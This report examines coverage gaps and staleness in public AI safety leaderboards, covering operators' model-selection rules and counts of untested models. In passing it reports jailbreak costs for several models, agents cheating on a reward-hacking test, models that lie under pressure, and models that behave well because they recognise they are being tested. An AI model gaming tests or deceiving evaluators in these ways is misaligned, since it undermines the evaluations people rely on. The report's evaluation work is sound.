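# Coverage gaps and staleness in public AI safety leaderboards

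## What a safety leaderboard is, and how coverage and staleness are measured

An AI safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or the companies that develop them, by their results on tests of harmful, dishonest or insecure behaviour. A typical test sends a model a few hundred requests it should refuse, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or a fraudulent email, and counts how often it complies. Other tests check whether a model lies under pressure or cheats on a task. The leaderboard's operator is the organisation that runs the table and decides what goes on it.

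Public safety leaderboards are fairly recent. Researchers at Stanford University launched one in November 2024, and Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues explained in *HELM Safety* why they thought it was needed. A survey had counted 102 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) since 2018, yet evaluators of the leading models were using only 12 of them as of March 2024. Developers who published safety results each chose their own few tests, so outsiders could not compare the results as they can on a leaderboard, where every model takes the same tests.

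A safety leaderboard helps a reader only if it ranks the models people use. Developers release new models every few weeks and the operator has to test each one, but the table stays online even if nobody is adding to it. Two measures describe how far a ranking falls short. Coverage is the share of a stated set of models that the leaderboard has tested. Staleness is how far the ranking has fallen behind the models in use, or behind the tests that can still distinguish between them.

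### Who runs the leaderboards

Operators come from several corners of the field:

- University: Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Safety.
- Nonprofit: the Center for AI Safety publishes a Risk Index of models, which it introduced in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. FAR.AI ranks models by how much it costs to break their safeguards, as FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes.
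- Industry consortium: MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, publishes safety grades under the name AILuminate.
- Evaluation company: Artificial Analysis, which compares models for people choosing between them, announced a safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). A second company keeps Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.
- Security vendor: F5 updates its ranking monthly in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, and Cisco runs a board based on multi-turn attacks, according to *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*.

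### How an operator produces a ranking

HELM Safety is a good example because its makers documented nearly every step. They first chose five tests to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The tests range in size from 100 plainly unsafe prompts in SimpleSafetyTests to 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes in BBQ.

The choice of tests can change a leaderboard's ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without machine-generated text designed to defeat refusals. With the added text, scores fell by about a quarter on average, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. Operators also exclude some harms deliberately. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and omitted bias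 and manipulation because the right response to them is a matter of judgement.

Next the operator picks the models. The Stanford group chose 24 based on their results on popular capability benchmarks, which measure performance rather than safety. The operator then needs access, either through the developer's paid online service or, for open-weight models, by downloading the model and running it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open ones locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. Only the closed models' scores can therefore include the effect of these filters. The company reasons that a motivated attacker would encounter each model this way, which seems fair, but the comparison is less useful to a buyer who plans to add filters to an open model.

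Once the operator has access to a model, it runs the test harness, the software that sends the questions to the model and scores the replies. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free-text answers need a judge, and because human judges are slow, other models do most of the judging. HELM Safety averaged the marks of two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Kaiyom and colleagues had tried others and found some unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable mark for only 73% of one weakly safeguarded model's replies, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. Judges also sometimes returned marks in a format that the software could not read. A judge can therefore fail on a new model's replies, and it also becomes outdated over time.

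Leaderboards then average each model's test scores. HELM Safety takes the plain mean of its five test scores, scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer; Claude Opus 4.5 led that table with 33.6 when the model was new in late 2025. Artificial Analysis combines the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first, and it gives more weight to the refusal rate. Any of these averages is misleading if a model has taken only some of the tests, because its average then covers different tests from those of other models.

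The operator sorts the averages, publishes the table, and then has to maintain it. It is hard to tell how much maintenance operators generally do. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, studied 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models, on all subjects and not just safety, and reported that 99.14% had only ever had one major release. But more than half of the boards were on Papers With Code, where most pages have no version history, so the researchers could not tell whether they had had a second release. Among the 479 boards where they could tell, nine had a second release and 98% did not. A major release means a significant change to the board, and an operator can add models for years without making one.

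On about 62% of the leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues examined, the operator could collect scores that others had measured. This takes little work, but the ranking is then only as trustworthy as the people who submitted the scores. On 41%, including the HELM boards, someone runs each model through the benchmark centrally (some boards do both). The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan also run their own tests. Operators that test centrally have to do new work for every new model.

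### Rankings of models and grades for companies

Some tables rank companies, such as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including whistleblower policy, published safety frameworks, outside testing and military contracts. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, with no fixed weight for any indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that such scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs. For example, a company with an excellent whistleblowing policy can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

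A company index does not become outdated with every model release, because a company's governance changes more slowly than its products. But the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from four outside sources of model benchmarks, including HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, so any outdated results in those sources affect the company grades.

Operators also differ in how they publish. Some run rolling leaderboards, which add models as they come out. Gray Swan, for example, has committed to testing each new release. Others publish dated editions, each with an evidence cut-off, after which no new results are included. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year. F5 combines the two approaches by publishing a new edition each month that adds new models and may change the scores of old ones. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points from one month to the next. Readers can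 easily mistake a snapshot for the live table. Artificial Analysis, for example, keeps its launch article online with the results as they stood on 1 December 2026, and publishes current results on a separate page.

### Coverage depends on the reference set

Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = models in the reference set with a current result ÷ all models in the reference set

The numerator of a coverage figure is usually easy to find, but the denominator depends on the choice of reference set, which can change the result greatly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four developers each sell one flagship (the most capable model a developer offers at a given date) and two smaller models, for twelve models in all. A leaderboard has current results for seven of them, one flagship and six smaller models, with at least one from every developer. The three untested flagships account for 60%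 of all use, and the two untested smaller models account for 5%.

| Reference set | Size | With a current result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on sale | 12 models | 7 | 58% |
| Flagships | 4 models | 1 | 25% |
| Developers, counting any tested model | 4 developers | 4 | 100% |
| All use of the twelve models | 100% of use | 35% | 35% |

A leaderboard can include results from every developer and still omit three of the four flagship models. Whether developer coverage or flagship coverage matters more depends on the reader. Someone buying a small, cheap model for a help desk has little reason to care about flagships, whereas an official worried about models helping people build weapons should care about them most. Coverage can also fall without any change to the leaderboard. If the only developer with a tested flagship releases a successor, flagship coverage drops from 25% to zero.

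Published counts rarely show a leaderboard's coverage, because operators tend to give the number of models they have tested without stating the reference set. The chart in Artificial Analysis's launch article displays 26 of 56 models, but this is a selection from the company's own list, not a coverage figure. Coverage also varies within a single leaderboard. In early December 2026, Gray Swan had reports on 78 models. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models (69% of the 78), and its test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, covered 20 (26%).

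### Three kinds of staleness

The simplest coverage gap is a missing model. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard in July 2026 with four models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By 18 November, the top three models on Artificial Analysis's capability index were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, none of which were in the launch results. FAR.AI has committed to adding new models as they are released, and the launch post doesn't show whether the live board has the same gap. A missing model is at least visible to readers who know to look for it.

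It is harder to spot a score that comes from an older version of a model. When HELM Safety was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, but its score was for the version of 20 June 2024, and Anthropic had released a newer version under the same name on 22 October. Kaiyom and colleagues warned readers of this. Their table of earlier safety testing also distinguishes between full evaluations, outdated ones (of a previous version only) and no evaluation. This is sensible, because simply recording whether a model had been tested would have given outdated results full credit.

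When nobody has tested a developer's flagship model, an older or smaller one can also serve as a stand-in, but its results can be misleading. In two Gray Swan reports dated six days apart, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on the reward-hacking test, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Using Hydrogen's result to estimate Neon's would have given more than double the true figure. This is only one pair on one test, and other pairs may well have closer results.

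A table can also list every current model and still be stale if its tests no longer distinguish between them. This is called saturation. The leading models all score near the top, so tiny differences determine their order. Kaiyom and colleagues already saw signs of saturation at launch, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* now marks one of their five tests as saturated, based on data from 81 models. Adding more models doesn't fix the problem. The operator has to replace the test, and scores from before and after the change are then not comparable.

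The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year before. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested can earn a good score even on a brand-new test.

### How old the evidence in an edition is

For dated editions, staleness has simple arithmetic. Let the evidence cut-off fall *c* days before publication, and let a new edition appear every *T* days. Somebody who reads the ranking *u* days after publication is looking at evidence that is at least *c* + *u* days old. Since *u* runs from 0 up to *T*, when the next edition takes over, the age runs from *c* to *c* + *T*. If readers arrive evenly over the period, *u* averages *T*/2, and so

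average age of the evidence = *c* + *T*/2

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published in July, so the delay before publication, *c*, is about 30 days. It publishes twice a year, so the interval between editions, *T*, is about 182 days. The evidence is 30 days old on the first day of an edition and 212 days old on the last, with an average age of 30 + 91 = 121 days, or four months. By comparison, a monthly leaderboard with no publication delay would average 15 days. If most readers come during the week of press coverage, the average age of the evidence they see is much closer to 30 days. If the next edition is late, *T* grows. On a frozen leaderboard, which stays online but receives no new results, the evidence keeps aging.

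The formula gives the age of the newest evidence an edition could contain, but some of the evidence will be older. The institute chose its companies partly from a capability ranking dated 11 April, 53 days before the main cut-off, so for that decision *c* is about 83 days and the average age is about 174 days. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date. The institute had kept the company in anyway because of its continued investment, but a newcomer that released a model at the same time would have had to wait for the next edition. Scores taken from another leaderboard also add that board's delay.

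Whether four months is long depends on how fast the models change. On 18 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) recorded that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol around the same time. The evidence in the Summer 2026 index was 168 days old that day and predated the public release of all six models.

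One company released four models in 49 days. At that pace, a developer would release about ten models during the average reader's delay of 121 days. This was an unusually busy period for the company, and not every release was a large improvement. Artificial Analysis rated Neon only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on its capability index. But even at a third of that pace, each developer would release about three new models during the same delay.

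## Operators' published rules for choosing models

Developers release models faster than most operators can test them, so an operator's rule for choosing models largely determines which coverage gaps its leaderboard has. Under the published rules, operators select models by capability, public interest, or region, take one flagship from each developer, or include a model because its developer asked or paid. Most operators combine several of these criteria, and some have published almost no rules.

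### Capability

Kaiyom and colleagues chose HELM Safety's 24 models by their results on capability benchmarks, but they did not name the benchmarks or set a minimum score, so an outsider cannot reproduce the list or work out which model would qualify next. Capability also cannot have been the only criterion, because three of OpenAI's five models on the list were dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was well behind GPT-4o by then.

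This is partly because the team used the same 24 models as AIR-Bench, another Stanford leaderboard, which tests models against risk categories taken from regulations and developers' own policies. Sharing a list lets readers compare a model's results on both boards, and it presumably saved work. But it also gives both boards the same gaps, so readers won't notice them by checking one board against the other.

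The Center for AI Safety launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025, with separate leaderboards for text abilities, vision and risk. The six tests on the risk board measure whether a model:

- answers hazardous virology questions
- gives in to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards)
- overstates its confidence on hard academic questions
- lies under pressure
- deceives or exploits others in text-based scenarios
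- causes harm in text adventure games

In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety described the models only as "frontier" systems, the usual term for the most capable models of the day, and gave no threshold or limit per developer. It said it ran every test itself so that the results would be comparable. Ranking the same models on capability and risk also let readers see how far the two can diverge, as with Gemini 3 Pro, which led both capability boards but came ninth on the risk board.

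Choosing models by capability makes sense when the concern is biological weapons or cyberattacks, but much less when it is harassment or fraudulent emails, which modest models can write well. A capability rule leaves out the small, cheap models that many businesses buy. It can also delay coverage, because someone has to measure a new model's capability before safety testers know whether it qualifies.

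### One flagship from each developer

FAR.AI's list is much shorter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the board, covers the latest flagship model from each of four "leading providers": Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Even a list of four models was hard to keep current during testing. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest public versions as of the week of 29 June 2026. By the week of 13 July, three of the four had successors, and FAR.AI tested those too. Without the extra round of testing, three of the four entries would have been out of date when FAR.AI published its results on 29 July.

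The main result was that the cost of breaking a model's safeguards varied widely between models. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one for either of those models would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

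All four models on the leaderboard are closed. The researchers chose closed models because a company hosting its own model can add extra defences, whereas an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can manipulate it directly. This reason makes sense for a test of safeguards, but it fits poorly with FAR.AI's own argument for the leaderboard, that an attacker refused by one model will try others until one complies. If so, the most important models to test are those with dangerous knowledge and the weakest safeguards, and some of these are probably not among the four. The team itself drafted harmful requests for the test with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is not on the leaderboard.

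Budget also affects how many models an operator can cover. Timm and colleagues judged it too expensive to run all 1,500 of their attacks on every test request, even for four models. An operator with a cheaper test can cover more models. The security vendor F5 added sixteen to its ranking in one month, according to its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two relatives of Sol that FAR.AI had not tested. Claude Fable 5 entered F5's ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. Testing only a few flagships may therefore correctly identify the highest- and lowest-ranked models, but it leaves buyers without results for the many models in between.

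Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform, which is based in China, covers many more developers. Its launch announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, says it covers 15 "leading developers worldwide" but gives no criterion for "leading". It lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. Concordia AI wanted to track changes over time, which one-off tests do not, so it needed several models from each developer rather than only the latest flagships. In its results, risk stayed low over a year in the GPT and Claude families, while DeepSeek's models became riskier in three of the four areas and then improved.

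The drawback is less frequent updates, because Concordia AI publishes its findings in dated reports. It announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 in *AI Safety in China* on 29 May. If the evidence cut-off was the end of March, the newest evidence was 59 days old by then. With a report every quarter, the average reader would see evidence about 105 days old (59 days plus half of a 91-day quarter).

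### Public interest

MLCommons wanted AILuminate to be useful to people who buy AI systems or manage their risks, and it chose the first systems mainly by public interest. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the four developers of greatest public interest. MLCommons didn't explain how it measured that interest, and counting users, sales, downloads or news stories could each produce a different list.

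It also included OLMo, a nonprofit's model, because it expected OLMo to do badly. OLMo was older than the other models and had less safety training, so its result would show how difficult the test was. A reader who assumed every entry was a popular product would misunderstand why OLMo was included.

MLCommons tests cheaper, more accessible systems as well as top performers, so its leaderboard is more useful than FAR.AI's to someone choosing a model for a help desk. Lesser-known developers fare worse under this rule, because a new company with a good model but little publicity has no obvious claim to inclusion, even if programmers are quickly adopting its model.

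Each AILuminate grade applies to one exact configuration. For example, MLCommons graded Mistral Large "Very Good" with a filter checking its output. The paper's rules require a developer that adds a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to describe the altered system as untested. This strict rule is probably right, since instructions can change how a model responds to harmful requests. It also means most products built on a tested model have no grade of their own.

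MLCommons has since announced a Benchmarking Policy that defines which systems it will include. The stated aim is to cover as many language models on the market as possible and keep up with their latest versions, which is far more ambitious than covering four well-known developers.

### Requests, payment and refusals

Some operators let developers request a test. MLCommons has a form for this, and at the launch of AILuminate it also gave companies that sponsored the work the option to be included. Sponsorship did not buy a better grade, but it still affects coverage, because a company is more likely to pay for a comparison it expects to do well in.

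Developers can also estimate how their models will perform before taking the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private judging software as the official one. Developers can repeat it until their models are ready. MLCommons allows only official results to appear under its name, so a disappointing practice result stays inside the company. The same restriction prevents outsiders from running the practice test on a model missing from the leaderboard and publishing the result as an AILuminate grade.

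A system can meet a leaderboard's requirements and still not receive a published grade. MLCommons' page of French results, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists grades for three systems and names three others that met the requirements but have no grade: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and an NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. If the reference set is these six systems, coverage is 50%.

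Naming the three was good practice, since few readers would otherwise know they were missing. But MLCommons did not say which providers had prohibited testing and which had asked to be omitted. The difference matters because a provider that withdraws its result after seeing it makes the board look safer than the market as a whole. Some of the missing developers may have weaker safeguards. Concordia AI found that biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan family, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. These were different tests, mostly of different models, so they are weak evidence about why any developer opted out.

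Scale AI, which sells evaluation software to AI developers among others, restricts repeat entries to its leaderboards. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company said that it funds the leaderboards itself and invited developers to email if they wanted a model tested. By default, however, a model qualifies only the first time its developer encounters the test prompts. A developer that logs what customers send to its service could find the prompts in the log after Scale AI tests one of its models, then train the next model on them.

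The rule protects the scores but reduces coverage. If Scale AI applied it strictly, each developer would get one round of testing per set of prompts, and its later models would wait until Scale AI wrote new prompts. Scale AI does allow exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk is low, and it greys out those entries on the leaderboard. These exceptions reduce the problem for large developers, whose launches are more likely to count as major.

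A developer can also obstruct a test by running filters that block prompts before they reach the model. Scale AI still ranks such models on its safety leaderboard, described in *Fortress*. It gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero and doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so blocking can only improve a model's scores. The zero is reasonable because the user gets no dangerous answer, but leaving blocked harmless prompts out of the refusal count hides from customers that those prompts also go unanswered.

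### Region and the choice of companies

The Future of Life Institute ranks companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it looked for developers that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing heavily. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

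The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition because the company was still investing, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. Mistral, the only European company of the nine, came last. The institute doesn't say whether Mistral would have qualified on capability alone. If not, the regional rule is the only reason readers can see how badly the best-known European developer scored.

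A fixed list of nine leaves out other serious developers, such as Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The institute plans to add companies and regions as the field changes. Unlike with AILuminate, a company cannot avoid a grade by refusing to cooperate. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the Summer edition, and the reviewers graded them on public evidence. Participation is one of the indicators, so a refusal can lower a company's grade.

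The institute used a capability ranking from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's listing rules therefore influence which companies the institute considers. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model must be available to the general public, through downloadable weights, a paid service or an app, or its developer must promise to release it within two weeks. It needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a stable rating. If a developer gives its best model only to selected customers, the ranking does not include that model.

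Arena also removes a model if public access through its developer's service ends within 30 days of launch. Access can end for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. A suspension that cut off public access for long enough would remove a leading model from the ranking, although its developer would probably still qualify through its older models.

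Arena lets developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. Critics said this favoured big companies. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, as long as Arena has the capacity. That rule can still favour big companies, since a company with more versions to submit gets more chances to find one that voters like. The effect on the Index is probably small, because the institute needs only a rough idea of which companies are near the top.

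Language can also affect which developers' models get tested. For each language AILuminate covers, MLCommons prioritized one developer of special interest in the country with the most speakers, and for French it chose Mistral. MLCommons now also lists Chinese as a test language, but promises public results only for systems tested in English and French.

### Adding and removing models

Operators have published more about the models they started with than about later changes to their boards. The table shows what they published in launch documents and rule pages.

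| Leaderboard | Can a developer ask for a test? | When the operator adds models | When an entry leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | No route given | No schedule given | No rule given |
| Center for AI Safety's risk board | No route given | No schedule given | No rule given |
| FAR.AI | No route given | As new models come out | No rule given |
| Scale AI | Yes, by email | Several times a year | No rule given |
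| AILuminate | Yes, by form | Continual updates are the aim | Old results become obsolete; cheating can bring a ban |
| Concordia AI's platform | No route given | In dated reports | No rule given |
| AI Safety Index | No, but companies can answer a survey | Twice a year | After a company falls behind, at the institute's discretion |

AILuminate has the clearest rule for old results. When MLCommons retires a version of the benchmark, anyone who publishes a result from it must call that result "obsolete" and warn readers not to base safety decisions on it. But if a developer replaces its model while the benchmark version is still current, the old model's grade needs no such label.

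MLCommons can also exclude a system whose developer has tuned it to the test without making it safer, for instance by teaching it to refuse everything in the listed hazard categories. Breaking the rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban. A ban protects buyers from a misleading grade but creates a coverage gap that might last for years, and a reader who doesn't know the reason could mistake the gap for an oversight.

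Arena retires older models from voting when, for example, their developers have released newer ones in the same series, and it publishes a list of retired models. Safety leaderboards tend to keep old entries. Scale AI still lists Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x22B on Fortress, next to models from late 2026. Keeping old entries helps customers who still run those models and shows progress over time, but it makes the length of a table a poor guide to its coverage of current models.

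### Whether operators follow their rules

Publishing a rule does not show that the operator followed it, and most of these rules are too vague for an outsider to check. The Future of Life Institute's choice is unusually easy to examine because the institute linked to an archived copy of the Arena ranking, which shows where each company stood on 11 April, and explained why it made an exception for DeepSeek. But it published no comparable record of how it judged each company's "continued investment".

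Kaiyom and colleagues described the nine models in their jailbreak comparison as a selection from the models they had evaluated, but one of the nine, GPT-4o mini, is not on the same article's list of 24 models. Either this was a slip or the team tested GPT-4o mini only for this comparison, probably, but they don't explain why the ranking omits a model with a published result.

The gap between rule and practice looks larger at Scale AI. In early December 2026, Fortress had 96 entries. Nine were marked as new, and four of those were versions of Gemini 4. Google's models had been on the board since Gemini 1.5, so most of these entries would not have qualified under the default rule of 2024. Scale AI has restated the rule since then, but it may have written new prompts, treated each release as a major launch, or decided that the rule makes no sense for a test with 500 published prompts. The Fortress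 page doesn't show which. The board is more current because Scale AI did not apply the rule strictly, but readers can't tell how much protection remains against models being trained on the test.

FAR.AI promised to add new models "on a rolling basis" but set no deadline, so a delay of several months would not strictly break the promise. Checking whether any of these operators followed its rules would require a record of every model it considered, with the release date, test date and reason for any omission. MLCommons' list comes closest, but it covers only systems whose providers opted out.

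## Counts of untested models and abandoned benchmarks

Leaderboard operators rarely list the models they have left out, so most evidence on the size of coverage gaps comes from outsiders' counts. These counts show how many models in a set had a result, or how many benchmarks had a recent update, on a given date, but not why the gaps arose.

### Safety results that developers publish themselves

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, compared seven prominent models on nine benchmarks of responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness and factual accuracy as well as safety. A tick in its table means that the model's developer reported a result on that benchmark. A matching table covers nine capability benchmarks. Counting the ticks in both gives these totals:

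| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and four models had none. The five results allow almost no comparisons between models. GPT-5.2's only result was on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that no other developer in the table reported, so at most one benchmark has results for two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. Stanford HAI noted the same imbalance between capability and safety reporting in its 2024 and 2025 editions.

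The 8% covers only results that developers published, not every test that has been run. Gemini 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, have no ticks for BBQ or HarmBench, but both models are on HELM Safety, which includes those two tests. Developers also run private tests. Stanford HAI accepts that the empty cells don't mean developers are ignoring safety, but complains that they rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks.

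The choice of benchmarks probably also adds blanks to the table. The responsible-AI benchmarks that the report dates are from 2021 to 2024, so a developer that has switched to a newer or harder test gets a blank. One of the nine, MakeMePay, comes from OpenAI's own collection, and rival companies have little reason to report it. The blanks in Grok 4.1's row may not reflect neglect of safety in particular, since xAI reported none of the nine capability benchmarks for it either.

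Even so, the choice of benchmarks can't easily explain a gap as large as 57% to 8%. Anyone comparing the safety of these seven models would have found almost no useful information in their developers' announcements, and would have needed a leaderboard.

### Which of the seven models were on a leaderboard

The same report includes a chart of HELM Safety scores for 39 models. Only two of the seven models in the table above are on it, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so flagship coverage is 29%. Yet all seven developers have at least one model on the chart:

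- For OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, the chart has earlier versions, such as GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.
- For Anthropic, it has Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model than Opus 4.5.
- For Mistral, it has Mistral Small 3.

The chart includes every company but only two of the seven models. It may be a selection from the full leaderboard, in which case HELM Safety's coverage was higher than 29%.

The report's AILuminate pages are further out of date. Stanford HAI names six systems graded "very good": Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4. None of them is among the seven, and Anthropic had released several generations of models since Claude 3.5. The report also reproduces results from MLCommons' separate jailbreak benchmark, which identifies models by number because it was still in beta. Readers cannot work out coverage from that chart or use it to choose a model.

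The same chapter included much more current results from Artificial Analysis's hallucination test. It covered 26 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and those three are newer than their counterparts among the seven. Annual publication therefore can't be the whole reason that the HELM Safety and AILuminate results were old. Stanford HAI observed that the best-known independent evaluators, including Artificial Analysis and Arena, put most of their effort into reasoning, coding and mathematics. Artificial Analysis has since added its safety index, so this may be changing.

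### Missing and stand-in models in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a different kind of count. The institute starts with a list of companies, looks up each one's flagship model on several safety benchmarks, and names the model whose score it used. Readers can therefore count how many flagships had results and how often the institute used another model's score instead.

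For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute looked up eight companies on HELM Safety. It found no result for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and left both columns blank. For DeepSeek, it used the score for R1, a model from earlier in 2025. Six of the eight companies had a score, or five if R1 doesn't count as a current flagship.

In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute had scores for all eight companies on AIR-Bench, the other Stanford leaderboard it used, but some of those scores were for stand-in models. GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller and older model, represented Z.ai, and Qwen3 235B represented Alibaba. Company coverage rose from 75% to 100%, while flagship coverage stayed at 63%.

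The two tables share a date and a Stanford software release but treat the missing models differently. The stand-ins probably gave reviewers some useful information about how Z.ai and Alibaba train their models. But GLM-4.5-Air's score of 0.55 out of 1, the third-lowest of the eight, doesn't show how GLM-4.6 would have scored.

Slow testing doesn't fully explain the blanks. The Stanford release dated 2 October 2025 includes a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September, so the team could sometimes add a model within days.

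For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked up nine companies on four sources: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM (an academic benchmark of truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other qualities) and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Eight had a score on every source. Meta had none because its flagship model, Muse Spark, was missing from all four. The institute printed "Not available" for Meta rather than use the older Llama 4 Maverick, which had a HELM Safety score of 0.91 in the previous edition.

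I think few readers would dispute that this was the better choice, since Muse Spark belongs to a new family of models. But it left Meta's reviewers with much less information.

Four of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain were blank for the company, and the reviewers based its D- in that domain on the other five, which include privacy, watermarking and military use.

The institute also judged three of the nine companies on different versions of their models in different parts of the Index:

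| Company | Bug bounties | Protection against fine-tuning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.2 | Grok 4.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) |

These differences between versions are small. They hardly matter for evidence such as a bug bounty programme, which usually covers the company's whole range, but they matter more when the evidence is a document about a single model. xAI's grade combines evidence on three models, and no customer uses all three at once.

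### Gaps hidden inside an average

Eight of nine companies with a score on each source gives a coverage of 89%, but two of those scores are incomplete. The Center for AI Safety's average normally covers six tests, with lower numbers being safer. Alibaba's model had no result on one of them, Agent Red Teaming, which measures how easily attackers can misuse an AI agent or hijack it with hidden instructions. Its published average of 56.32 is the mean of the other five:

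(99.5 + 66.3 + 38.5 + 60.1 + 17.2) ÷ 5 = 56.32

Most models did badly on Agent Red Teaming, so missing it helped Alibaba. Recalculating its nearest rivals' averages without that test reverses the order:

| Company | Published average | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 56.32 | 56.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.70 | 55.62 |
| DeepSeek | 60.20 | 54.10 |

Alibaba ranked fifth of eight on the published averages but seventh on the shared tests. To stay ahead of Google DeepMind over all six tests, it would have needed a score below about 64.5 on Agent Red Teaming, and only Anthropic and OpenAI scored that low.

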